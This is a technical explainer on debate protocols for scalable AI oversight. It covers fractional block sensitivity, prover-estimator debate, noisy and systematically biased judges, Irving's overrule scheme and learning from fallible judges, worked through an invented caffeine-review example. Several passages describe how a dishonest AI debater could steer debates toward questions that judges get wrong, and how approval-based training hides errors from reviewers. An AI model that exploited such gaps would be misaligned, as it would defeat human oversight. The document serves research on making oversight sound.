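Voting greatly reduces the effect of independent errors, but it makes the argument less stable when Bob can choose how the errors are related. To overturn a condition, he has to make three of its five pieces of evidence fail together. If he varies which three fail, each piece needs to fail only 60 per cent as often as the condition does. Without the vote, the condition would depend on a single piece of evidence, which would have to fail every time the condition did.

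Stability under the corrected definition therefore depends on the rule and the true answers, not on whether the evidence is independent. A designer can improve stability by choosing a conclusion that still holds despite several failures, such as one based on the majority rule. This is not always possible. For example, a study with random assignment and eight other strengths still has a clear flaw if its examiners knew who had taken caffeine.

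Barnes made a similar objection to the 2025 version. In her view, it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step, and it does not solve the examples from the original physics debates. She also thought that the honest debaters in those experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical sub-claims, while prover-estimator debate would handle sub-claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

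### Open questions about independence

UK AISI lists five questions about independent evidence in its research agenda, which it wrote with the 2025 definitions in mind:

1. How can anyone tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent? UK AISI expects the answer to vary by field, and perhaps to differ between experimental results and abstract arguments.
2. Which formulation of independence does a soundness proof need, and could a different one also provide stability?
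3. For which topics does a condition like *s*-supportedness hold, and how could an experiment test it?
4. Can a debate settle whether its own evidence is independent?
5. Would methods built on Bayesian reasoning need a weaker form of independence?

Two papers from 2026 are relevant to the second question. The corrected version of the prover-estimator debate paper proves its theorems without assuming independent evidence, and Li and colleagues use the same notion of stability. Neither paper shows how to establish that five documents have separate sources, so a designer who relies on a vote still has to justify that assumption.

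The fourth question runs into the problem with Alice's extra sub-claim, unless someone finds a method that is especially good at settling questions about independence, a possibility UK AISI raises. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose starting with a simpler test of whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence for a claim, can tell if they are independent.

For some topics it isn't clear what independent evidence would be. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who commented on the 2025 protocol, proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence on that question.

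## Limiting how much rests on any one piece of evidence

A protocol can forbid arguments in which a few errors could overturn the conclusion, instead of estimating how unstable an argument is. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice states her answer to every sub-claim, and she loses at once if her conclusion is too easy to overturn. The test uses fractional block sensitivity, which anyone can compute from the agreed rule and Alice's stated answers without knowing the true answers.

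### Computing the number

A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Suppose Alice marks 66 of the 99 studies as counting, and the conclusion requires at least 50. Any 17 of those 66 marks form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 49.

To compute fractional block sensitivity, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0 and make the total as large as possible:

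maximise Σ *w*(*B*), where for each sub-claim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

For the 66 marked studies, the best choice is to give every set of 17 the same weight. Each study is in 17/66 of these sets, so the total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9, before any study reaches its limit.

This linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum. It gives a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0 to each sub-claim instead of each block:

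minimise Σ *t*(*i*), where the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

Here each marked study gets 1/17 and the others get 0, which again adds up to 66/17.

The two programs describe a game of hide-and-seek in which a liar chooses which marks to falsify and a checker chooses one answer to inspect. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* uses a game of this kind in a proof. The block weights set how often the liar uses each set of false marks, and the dual weights set how often the checker inspects each answer. If both play as well as possible, the checker finds a lie with probability 17/66 here, which is 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

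| Alice's claim | What would overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies count, and 50 are needed | Any 17 marks | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 count, and 50 are needed | Any one mark | 50 |
| All 99 are sound, and all must be | Any one answer | 99 |
| Study 12 alone is flawed, and all 99 must be sound | The answer on study 12 | 1 |
| 66 of 99 count, and the statistics are also correct | The answer on the statistics, or any 17 marks | 4.9 |

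The third and fourth rows use the same rule, but one flawed study is enough to show that it fails. In the last row, the statistics get a weight of 1 and each marked study gets 1/17, so the checker inspects the statistics about 20 per cent of the time and each marked study about 1.2 per cent of the time. Robust one-prover proofs correspond to giving every answer the same weight, which in this case would have to be 1, for a total of 100 instead of 4.9.

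The dual is also called fractional certificate complexity. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) defines it alongside ordinary certificate complexity. An ordinary certificate is a set of answers that settles the conclusion by itself, such as 50 confirmed marks in the caffeine review. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) describe a verifier that accepts some risk of error to ask fewer questions. It checks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's weight. With the 66 marks, it reads each marked study with probability 1/17, or 3.9 studies on average. If 17 marks are false, it finds at least one 64 per cent of the time.

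### The rules of the debate

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a rule for combining answers, a number of levels *d* and a limit ρ on fractional block sensitivity. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into *q* sub-claims and answers each one. If the rule does not turn these answers into the answer she has already given, she loses.
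3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the dual weights. This becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After *d* splits, a reader judges the claim that is left. Alice wins if the reader's answer matches hers.

An honest Alice wins every time, whatever Bob does, if she can find splits that stay within the limit and can answer all the sub-claims. With *q* = 99 and *d* = 5, she answers 495 sub-claims in a debate.

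Bob's part needs only arithmetic and random numbers, so a short program could play it. This helps a designer who doubts they can find an honest and equally able opponent. The arithmetic is easy for a majority rule, but an arbitrary rule for 99 answers could have nearly 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks. The designer should therefore choose a rule whose sensitive blocks have a simple description.

### Catching a false claim

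Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would change the rule's output from her answer to the true one. *B* is therefore a sensitive block, so its dual weights sum to at least 1. All the dual weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.

Alice must then defend a false answer one level down, where the same argument applies. After *d* levels, she has either broken a rule or is defending a false answer in front of a reader, with probability at least

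1/ρ^*d*

Bob samples sub-claims so that he has a fair chance of picking at least one error from any set of errors large enough to matter. He doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false to do this.

The bound also shows how the protocol treats the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. Each split in such an argument produces two assertions that must both hold, which gives a fractional block sensitivity of 2. After ten splits, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false statement, which is no better than picking at random. If the designer sets ρ below 2, Alice loses at her first split, but an honest Alice whose argument has the same form also loses.

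The savings come from rules that tolerate several errors. Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each of five levels, and ρ is 4. Checking everything would take 99⁵ final questions, or about 9.5 billion. Each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so 4,714 debates catch it at least 99 per cent of the time. If the designer raises ρ to 50 to allow the closest majorities, that minimum probability falls to about 1 in 312 million. A rule that requires all 99 sub-claims to hold at every level saves nothing.

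### Compared with prover-estimator debate

Both protocols handle the same class of arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. In their protocol, Bob states a joint distribution over the sub-claims. Let *w*(*B*) be the probability he assigns to being wrong about exactly the sub-claims in *B*. If his probability of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the blocks containing that sub-claim have total weight at most ε. The chance of a wrong conclusion is the total weight of the sensitive blocks. Maximizing this chance is the first linear program with its limits multiplied by ε.

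The guarantees differ in strength. Li and colleagues' bound holds for each false claim, not just on average over a set of questions. Their protocol also makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob may need a different strategy whenever Alice changes hers. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side's best strategy is fixed.

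Bob also has much less work to do. With a simple rule such as a majority, he can handle 99 sub-claims at a time, far too many for prover-estimator debate. But both protocols need on the order of ρ^*d* debates before a developer sees a clear difference between honest and dishonest play.

### Why a better protocol would need more than questions

Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker asks *m* questions in all. Then for any true conclusion there is a false one, with some of the final answers reversed, for which the checker's chance of accepting differs by at most

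*m*/ρ^*d*

To be right 99 per cent of the time in both cases, the checker must ask at least 0.98ρ^*d* questions, or 1,004 when ρ^*d* is 1,024. This holds even if it sees the whole tree of sub-claims, chooses each question based on earlier answers, talks to Alice without limit and has an honest Bob's help.

The case with one level and one question shows why. However the checker picks a study, some set of 17 marked studies contains its choice with probability at most 17/66. If exactly those marks are false, the checker usually misses them. The full proof finds such a set at every level and multiplies the probabilities.

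The proof assumes that all the final questions are different. If 99 sub-claims all depended on whether one exam was valid, a single reading would settle them. Real reviews can fall between these extremes, as when 30 of the 66 marked studies share a faulty exam. The shared fault makes Alice easier to catch if readers recognise it. Bob then picks a false mark with probability 30/66, or 45 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when only 17 marks are false. Unlike a vote over supporting documents, the protocol does not require the pieces of evidence to fail independently.

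The bound includes Bob's queries to the oracle as well as the verifier's. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same claim with one question to a reader, but only because the provers do work on the order of *q*^*d*, which is usually too much. Li and colleagues conclude that a better protocol would have to use something about human judgement beyond the answers to questions, but they leave open what that could be.

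### What the repetitions average over

The 4,714 debates in the example average over Bob's random choices, which lead to different final questions. The random numbers behind those choices must be independent of everything Alice has said, and she must not be able to predict them. Li and colleagues model the reader as a fixed function whose answers are correct by definition, so the guarantee doesn't average over readers or use fresh answers from them.

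One loss is enough to reject Alice, because an honest Alice never loses. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) treats the same situation as a choice between two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with probability ε. A single head identifies the second coin, and it takes on the order of 1/ε tosses of that coin to see one.

This strictness penalises an Alice who makes honest mistakes. Suppose the review has one level, where 16 debates are enough to catch a false conclusion 99 per cent of the time. If 65 of her 66 marks are right, her conclusion is still true, but Bob picks the one wrong mark at least once in 16 debates about 22 per cent of the time.

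### Adding mistakes by readers

Li and colleagues do not analyse readers who make mistakes, so the results below are a new calculation based on their theorem. Suppose the reader of the final question is wrong with probability *e* < ½, independently each time.

An honest Alice always ends with a true answer, so she loses a debate with probability *e*. Let *a* be the probability that a dishonest Alice ends with a false answer. The reader contradicts a false answer with probability 1 − *e* and a true one with probability *e*, so she loses with probability

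*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

The theorem guarantees that *a* is at least 1/ρ^*d*. Breaking a rule only makes her more likely to lose, so in every case she loses with probability at least

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)/ρ^*d*

One loss no longer proves anything. The verifier has to count losses over many debates and decide which of two nearly equal rates produced them. Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, use the standard result that telling two coins apart takes on the order of 1/*H*² tosses, where *H*² is the Hellinger divergence. For coins with probabilities *a* and *b* of heads, it is, up to a constant factor,

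(√*a* − √*b*)² + (√(1 − *a*) − √(1 − *b*))²

If *a* is 0 and *b* is small, this quantity is about *b*. If *a* is *e* and *b* is larger than *e* by a much smaller amount δ, it is about δ²/(4*e*(1 − *e*)). Since δ is (1 − 2*e*)/ρ^*d*, the number of debates grows as ρ^(2*d*) instead of ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4, each extra level multiplies the number of debates by 16 instead of 4. This faster growth begins once *e* is well above 1/ρ^*d*, which is about 0.1 per cent in the five-level example.

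In the table, ρ = 4, *d* = 5, and the target error is 1 per cent in each direction. All the numbers in the last column except the first come from the normal approximation.

| Reader is wrong | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses at least | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.098% | 4,714 |
| 1% of the time | 1% | 1.096% | 245,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 10.078% | 3.2 million |
| 30% | 30% | 30.039% | 30 million |

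These figures also assume that the verifier knows *e*. If it knows only that readers are wrong between 9 and 11 per cent of the time, an honest debater could also have a loss rate of 10.078 per cent, so more debates do not help. Measuring *e* to within half the gap, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 3.9 million test questions with known answers.

The test questions would also have to be as difficult as the questions that end debates, and Alice influences which questions those are. Suppose readers are wrong 10 per cent of the time on typical questions and 5 per cent on easy ones. A dishonest Alice who splits her claims so that debates end in easy questions may lose as little as 5.09 per cent of the time, about half as often as an honest Alice whose debates end in typical questions.

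Persistent mistakes have a different effect. If a committee has filed one ruling on each final question, an honest Alice who predicts the rulings still never loses, and the original theorem applies without extra debates. The verdict then follows from the committee's rulings, including the wrong ones.

### Asking again before counting a loss

When mistakes are fresh, repeating the final question takes much less work than repeating whole debates. Even asking every question often enough for a reliable majority multiplies the number of questions by only a logarithmic factor, as in the noisy-answer model of Feige, Raghavan and colleagues.

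*A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) proves a general lower bound for the same model. If, on average over all possible lists of answers, *I* answers could each reverse the conclusion alone, then every procedure needs at least on the order of *I* log *I* noisy answers. Conclusions that often depend on single answers therefore require many answers to check when the readers are unreliable.

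In the debate, the verifier can reduce the number of readings further by asking again only when the first reader contradicts Alice. Suppose readers are wrong 10 per cent of the time. After each contradiction, the verifier puts the question to 17 new readers and records a loss only if most of them also contradict her. It rejects her after one such loss. To catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time, it needs 5,238 debates, slightly more than before, because the first reader sometimes agrees with a lie. It wrongly rejects an honest Alice 0.6 per cent of the time. The total is about 14,000 readings, compared with 3.2 million when the verifier counts losses instead.

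This method also needs only an upper limit on *e*, not its exact value. If readers are wrong at most 30 per cent of the time, asking 113 new readers after each contradiction is enough, for a total of about 235,000 readings.

The caffeine review has one level and 66 marks, so it needs far less. If readers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, running 18 debates and using seven new readers after each contradiction takes about 31 readings. Without Alice's marks, the verifier would have to find out for itself whether at least 50 studies count. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) gives a formula for the number of noisy answers this takes in the worst case. For the review, that number is about 480, or nearly five per study.

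If Bob can predict readers' answers to small questions, even the five-level debate needs only five readings. Alice and Bob hold all 4,714 debates without readers, and Bob then names one final answer that he thinks is false. Five readers judge only that question. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. Bob only has to recognise a false answer once his random choices have led to it, rather than find the flaw in the whole argument.

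The new readers' errors must be independent given the true answer to the question, so a text that misleads most of its readers is a problem here too. Letting Bob choose the question makes this problem worse, because a dishonest Bob can search thousands of true final answers for one that most readers would call false.

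## Handling errors that judges share

A dishonest Bob who searches for true answers that most readers would call false is looking for errors that readers share. Suppose 60 per cent of methodologists overrate large studies and would wrongly call study 12 sound because it is large. Asking more methodologists then makes a wrong majority more likely, and with 133 of them the chance is 99 per cent.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, attributes systematic errors to limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, among other causes. The institute's agenda on complexity theory describes judges' biases as highly correlated across judges and over time, so asking another judge or asking again later is unlikely to help. The formula for correlated judges shows how little extra judges add, but a designer still needs a way to handle questions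 that most judges get wrong.

### Assuming a limit on the errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving starts from a full check that would be safe if readers made no errors, or only random ones, but is unsafe with real readers. He adds an assumption about the readers and looks for a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption holds. His candidate is

P(*H* is wrong on *x*) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from μ

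*H* is the human oracle and μ is a probability distribution over questions. When readers disagree, we can take "wrong" to mean that most of them would answer incorrectly. The assumption limits the number of such questions but doesn't specify which ones they are. Irving hopes designers can handle errors in known places by other means. For example, if readers overrate large studies, the designer could hide the sample sizes.

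For some mathematical functions, a limit like this is enough to recover the right answer to every question. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes self-correctors, which Blum and colleagues introduced in 1993. Suppose a program should multiply by 7 modulo 101 but is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, including 12. A self-corrector finds the answer for 12 by picking a random number *r*, running the program on 12 + *r* and on *r*, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each of these inputs is uniformly random, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 10 per cent, and the majority result over many values of *r* is almost certainly right.

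A verifier can't disguise a question about study 12 like this, because there is no "study 12 plus a random study" for a methodologist to judge. Irving's protocol instead accepts only conclusions that would still hold despite the errors.

### Letting Bob overrule the readers

In this version of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also gets a limited power to replace readers' answers:

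1. Bob chooses a rule *R* that marks each possible question with 1 if he will overrule the readers on it and 0 if he won't.
2. *R* may mark at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Alice and Bob debate. If the debate reaches a question that *R* marks with 0, the readers' answer counts. If *R* marks it with 1, Bob can put any answer he likes in its place.

Irving says that when Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win in equilibrium if and only if she has an argument that tolerates errors on a share ε of questions. Bob can always overrule the wrong answers, so a false claim that depends on them fails.

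In the caffeine review, let μ give equal weight to the 99 questions of the form "Does study 12 count?", and let ε be 0.1. Bob can then overrule nine answers. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 studies really count. The readers may wrongly count nine others, which would bring their total to 58, but Bob can bring it back to 49 by overruling any nine of those 58 answers. He doesn't need to know which ones are wrong.

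An honest Alice can lose even when her conclusion is true, unless it holds by a wide margin. If 66 studies count and the readers wrongly reject nine of them, 57 remain. Bob can reduce that to 48, so Alice loses. She is certain to win only if at least 68 studies count, because both the readers' errors and Bob's overruling can lower the total.

| ε | Answers Bob can overrule | Readers' total that Alice needs | True total that guarantees she wins |
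|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 69 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 74 | 98 |

If Bob can overrule 25 or more answers, no true conclusion is certain to pass. A rule that all 99 studies must be sound fails if he can overrule even one answer.

Asking more questions about each study helps only if readers answer the new questions more reliably. Suppose the designer replaces each question with three narrower ones, for a total of 297, and takes the majority of the three answers. With ε still at 0.1, Bob can overrule 29 answers, enough to reverse 14 studies instead of nine. If readers are wrong on only 3 per cent of the narrower questions, he can overrule eight answers and reverse four studies.

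Chen and colleagues assume a similar tolerance in their robust one-prover proofs, but they count errors as a share of the questions asked during the computation. Irving's μ may include many questions that are never asked during the review.

### Which questions μ should contain

Irving distinguishes two distributions of questions. A natural distribution consists of questions people normally receive, such as those methodologists meet in their work. The induced distribution consists of the questions that debates end with once Alice and Bob have learned to play well. A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but may not know the natural one.

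Suppose methodologists normally meet 10,000 questions equally often, and most methodologists get the same 100 wrong, all about an unusual trial design. The majority answer is then wrong 1 per cent of the time. If Alice learns to steer debates towards that design, 80 per cent of debates may end in one of those 100 questions. The majority answer would then be wrong in at least 80 per cent of debates, although the methodologists have not changed.

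This can happen even if Alice does not intend to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies equally to a prover rewarded in training for convincing readers.

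The choice of μ also determines how much power Bob has. If ε is 1 per cent of the natural distribution, he can overrule all 100 bad questions and defeat Alice's strategy. But he can also overrule any other 100 questions, and an honest argument on a narrow topic may depend entirely on those. If ε is 1 per cent of the induced distribution, his power is in proportion to the debate, but the assumption about the readers is false because they are wrong on 80 per cent of those questions.

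A designer who knows both distributions can check how far apart they are. If no question comes up more than *C* times as often in debates as it does naturally, readers are wrong on at most a fraction *C*ε of the questions in debates. If ε is 1 per cent and *C* is 5, this limit is 5 per cent. In the example, the 100 bad questions come up 80 times as often in debates, so the limit is at least 80 per cent. The protocol could return no verdict whenever *C* is too large.

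### A saved copy of Bob

Even if everyone agrees on μ, Bob can't write out *R*, because it has to cover every question the verifier might ask. If he decided only when a question came up, he could overrule every answer that hurt him and claim that he would have left all the others alone. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination by using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the rule:

1. The debate begins with the main question.
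2. The verifier saves Bob's state at that point. This saved copy is Cliff.
3. To find out whether Bob may overrule the readers on a question, the verifier asks Cliff, then restores him to the saved state.
4. The verifier draws random questions from μ and checks that Cliff marks no more than a share ε of them.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff marks. Both of them act after the verifier has saved Cliff, so both can know how he will reply.

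The check in step 4 takes none of the readers' time because only Cliff answers. About 3,100 questions are enough to distinguish a rate of 1 per cent from 2 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of error in each direction.

Cliff has to know from the start which answers he would overrule anywhere in the debate, and Irving says that working this out could be very hard. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from claim to sub-claim, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question. For example, the arguments about study 12 and study 60 may both depend on whether the same exam was valid. The designer can't simply give each branch its own share of Bob's allowance, because the exam belongs to both branches and Cliff must treat it the same way in each.

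Irving is also unsure what happens when Alice and Bob have limited computing power. Bob can then use only rules with a short description, and the readers' real errors may not follow any such rule. Irving suspects that some meaningful guarantee still holds, but he has not proved one.

Prover-estimator debate has no defence of this kind yet. Whether Bob, the estimator, could prevent questions that exploit systematic human bias is on UK AISI's list of open problems. Bowkis and colleagues argue more broadly that existing oversight protocols, including debate, can't properly combine judgements whose uncertainties are correlated, whether because reviewers share a bias or because several studies share a method.

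### Can anyone measure ε?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to check the readers' answers against. Irving suggested two approaches.

The first is to judge a sample of questions more carefully, for instance by giving a team of experts plenty of time, and see how often ordinary readers disagree with the result. This gives some information about ε if the designer knows μ, which Irving concedes is hard. If the team were always right and the ordinary readers made no errors on 459 questions, the designer could conclude with 99 per cent confidence that ε is at most 1 per cent.

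But a careful team may share some of the ordinary readers' errors. Suppose the readers disagree with the team on 8 per cent of questions, and the team is wrong on 5 per cent. The readers' true error rate could be anywhere from 3 to 13 per cent. It is 13 per cent if they agree with the team on everything the team gets wrong, as a shared bias would make them do.

In Irving's other approach, the developer raises ε until the protocol starts to reject too much useful work, then lowers it a little. If typical caffeine reviews have 66 studies that readers accept, the developer could let Bob overrule up to 16 answers, which makes ε about 0.16. This is the strictest setting that still lets those reviews pass, but it gives no evidence that readers are wrong on fewer than 16 questions. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", but he expects developers to need it for many safety settings.

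Roger Dearnaley argued in the same discussion for a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and their error rate also depends on their skills and the difficulty of the task. Some causes produce mostly random errors, while others, such as manipulation by flattery, push people in a predictable direction. A single ε doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error. If a designer could predict some of the directed errors, Bob's allowance would only have to cover the errors whose locations were still unknown.

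### When the whole topic fits inside ε

Wei Dai's other objection is that the protocol would reject some true claims. He imagined replacing the human oracle with a halting oracle, which determines whether any given computer program eventually stops, something no ordinary program can do in every case. Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. Only a tiny share of the oracle's answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overrule all of the relevant ones. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

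The caffeine review has the same problem if μ is broad. Suppose μ covers 100,000 questions about research methods and ε is only 0.1 per cent. Bob can overrule 100 answers, which is enough for all 99 studies. Alice loses even if every study is sound and every reader says so. In the earlier example, ε was much larger, at 10 per cent, but Bob could overrule only nine answers because μ contained only the review's questions.

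Dai wasn't sure how relevant his analogy was, and he asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question. Bob does in the version with Cliff, because the verifier saves Cliff after the debate has begun. Irving replied only about how to set ε and did not answer this objection.

Restricting μ to one topic would protect Alice, but the designer would then have to assume that readers are mostly right on that topic. This is stronger than assuming a low error rate across all of research methods, and it is least plausible on topics where readers share a blind spot.

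### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

All of these protocols assume that Alice and Bob can already predict the readers' answers. During training they have to learn this from verdicts, some of which are wrong. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, model the process as a series of rounds:

1. A question arrives, and Alice predicts yes or no.
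2. Alice and Bob exchange arguments.
3. The judge says which answer the exchange supports.
4. Alice's prediction counts as a mistake if it differs from the true answer, which neither she nor Bob ever sees.

The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. A reliable judge follows a fixed rule under which the side with the true answer can always win by arguing well. A fallible judge departs from that rule in up to *k* rounds, which can be any of the rounds. The debate learning dimension, *d*, is the smallest upper limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when the judge is reliable.

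The results about fallible judges concern debaters who cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible, because competition can hinder learning even when the judge is reliable. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, competing debaters make mistakes in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total.

To illustrate the main construction, suppose the question in every round is whether the exam in study 12 is faulty. The exam has 100 items, at most one of which is faulty. The judge recognises the fault only when a debater points to that item, and the debaters, Alice and Bob, can each point to one item per round.

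With a reliable judge, Alice and Bob can check the whole exam in 50 rounds. If Alice alternates between yes and no in the meantime, she makes 25 mistakes and then knows the answer, so *d* is 25. If the judge may overlook the fault up to ten times, a single "no fault" verdict no longer clears an item, so they have to point to each one 11 times. This takes 550 rounds, and Alice makes 275 mistakes if she keeps alternating.

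A cleverer strategy can reduce that number, but only by a constant factor. Whatever Alice does, she makes about 125 mistakes or more in the first 500 rounds, averaged over the possible judges in the construction. At most ten wrong verdicts, or 2 per cent, therefore lead to wrong predictions in about a quarter of the rounds. (The printed proof gives a bound about twice as high because it treats a faulty and a sound exam as equally likely even after a long run of "no fault" verdicts. Correcting this doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only the rate of growth.)

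In general, for every *d* there is a set of possible judges for which the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *kd*. Ordinary online learning, in which the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each prediction, is much more forgiving. If *k* of those answers are wrong, the learner can keep its mistakes to about

*k* + *O*(√(*kL*) + *L*)

where *L* measures how hard the problem is with correct answers. Over a long run, its error rate falls to the share of wrong answers. In debate learning, it may never fall that far.

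Lechner and colleagues also give a method that limits the effect of wrong verdicts. Alice runs 4*k* copies of a good learner and predicts what most of them predict. In each round, one copy picked at random supplies the arguments, and only that copy sees the verdict. A wrong verdict misleads only one copy, so at least 3*k* copies never see one. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2*k* copies are wrong, and at least *k* of those have seen only correct verdicts. The copy picked in that round is one of these with probability at least ¼. Copies that have seen only correct verdicts can make at most 4*kd* mistakes in total in the rounds when they are picked, so Alice makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average.

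Wrong verdicts can prevent learning even when they come at random. In another of their examples, the true answer is the same in every round, and a reliable judge gives the right verdict for three of the four possible exchanges of arguments. Alice and Bob can choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts, which leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long training lasts. But suppose that in a random third of the rounds, the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the arguments. The right verdict then comes up ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the time, so Alice and Bob can't learn the answer from the verdicts. Alice is wrong in half of all rounds, and more training does not help.

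A bias that readers share keeps causing wrong verdicts after ten rounds. If a fixed fraction of verdicts is wrong, the number of wrong verdicts, *k*, grows with the length of training. The limit of 16*kd* mistakes guarantees something only if it is lower than the number of rounds, which requires that fraction to be below 1/(16*d*). With *d* = 25, the judge would have to be wrong in fewer than one round in 400.

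## Testing independence on real judges

A designer has to measure whether readers make errors on the same questions, using questions with known answers. A proof can't establish this, because it depends on the readers and on what they read.

### Four ways to ask twice

Suppose the designer collects 200 trials whose authors say that the examiners did not know who had taken caffeine. The statement is false in all 200, as investigators later found by questioning the examiners. Each trial has two documents that bear on the statement, the published paper and the data file. Readers use one document to judge whether the statement is true, and the designer arranges four kinds of repeat:

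1. The same reader judges the same document again after several months. Nobody tells the reader that it is a repeat.
2. A second reader judges the same document.
3. A second reader judges the other document from the same trial.
4. The same reader judges a different trial.

For each kind of repeat, the designer counts how often both verdicts are wrong. If a single verdict is wrong with probability *q*, the correlation between the two errors is

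*r* = (P(both wrong) − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

The data in the table are invented, with *q* = 30 per cent. The last two columns convert each correlation into an effective number of judges.

| Repeat | Both wrong | Correlation | Nine verdicts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reader, same document | 23.7% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two readers, same document | 15.3% | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
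| Two readers, two documents, same trial | 11.1% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Same reader, different trials | 11.1% | 0.1 | – | – |

If the contributions simply add up, subtracting these correlations splits the variance of the errors:

- The trial accounts for 10 per cent, because errors still coincide when both the reader and the document change. The lead author may have written both documents.
- The document accounts for another 20 per cent (0.3 − 0.1).
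- The reader accounts for 10 per cent, because some readers make more mistakes whatever they read.
- The remainder is 60 per cent. Half of it is a reader's settled reaction to a particular document (0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1), and the other half changes from one occasion to the next.

Asking the same reader again averages out only the 30 per cent that changes between occasions. Using new readers averages out 70 per cent, and giving each new reader a new document averages out 90 per cent.

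The designer should analyse true and false statements separately. Suppose readers wrongly reject 40 per cent of true statements and wrongly accept 10 per cent of false ones, with independent errors in each group. Pooling equal numbers of both produces a misleading correlation of 0.12 between two readers' errors.

Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often a majority is wrong, so the designer should measure that directly. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of people learning to read cancer scans, describes a method that forms every possible group of three participants and compares the accuracy of their majority verdicts with what three independent judges of the same individual skill would reach. For readers who are right 70 per cent of the time, that benchmark is 78 per cent. If real groups of three reach only 73 per cent, shared errors have removed most of the benefit of voting.

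Two hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of a small correlation, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. A measured correlation of 0.1 is therefore compatible with no correlation and with 0.24, and at 0.24 any number of readers would provide no more evidence than about four independent ones. Reducing the margin to 0.02 takes about 9,600 pairs. In the stochastic debate protocol, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to make an honest Alice lose most disputes, and distinguishing 0.01 from zero takes about 38,000 pairs.

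The same data can test *s*-supportedness, which requires each piece of evidence to be reliable whatever answers the other pieces lead to. In the invented data, the condition fails because a reader of the second document is wrong 37 per cent of the time when a reader of the first was wrong, compared with 30 per cent overall. Confirming that the condition holds would be much harder. If the permitted error rate is 2.5 in a million, the designer would need about 1.8 million tests without a single error to be 99 per cent confident that the rate is no higher.

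### What agreement cannot reveal

Without known answers, the designer can still measure how often a reader gives the same answer when asked again and how often readers agree with each other. These measurements help when the guarantee is only to match the readers' own full check, but they do not show how often readers make the same mistake.

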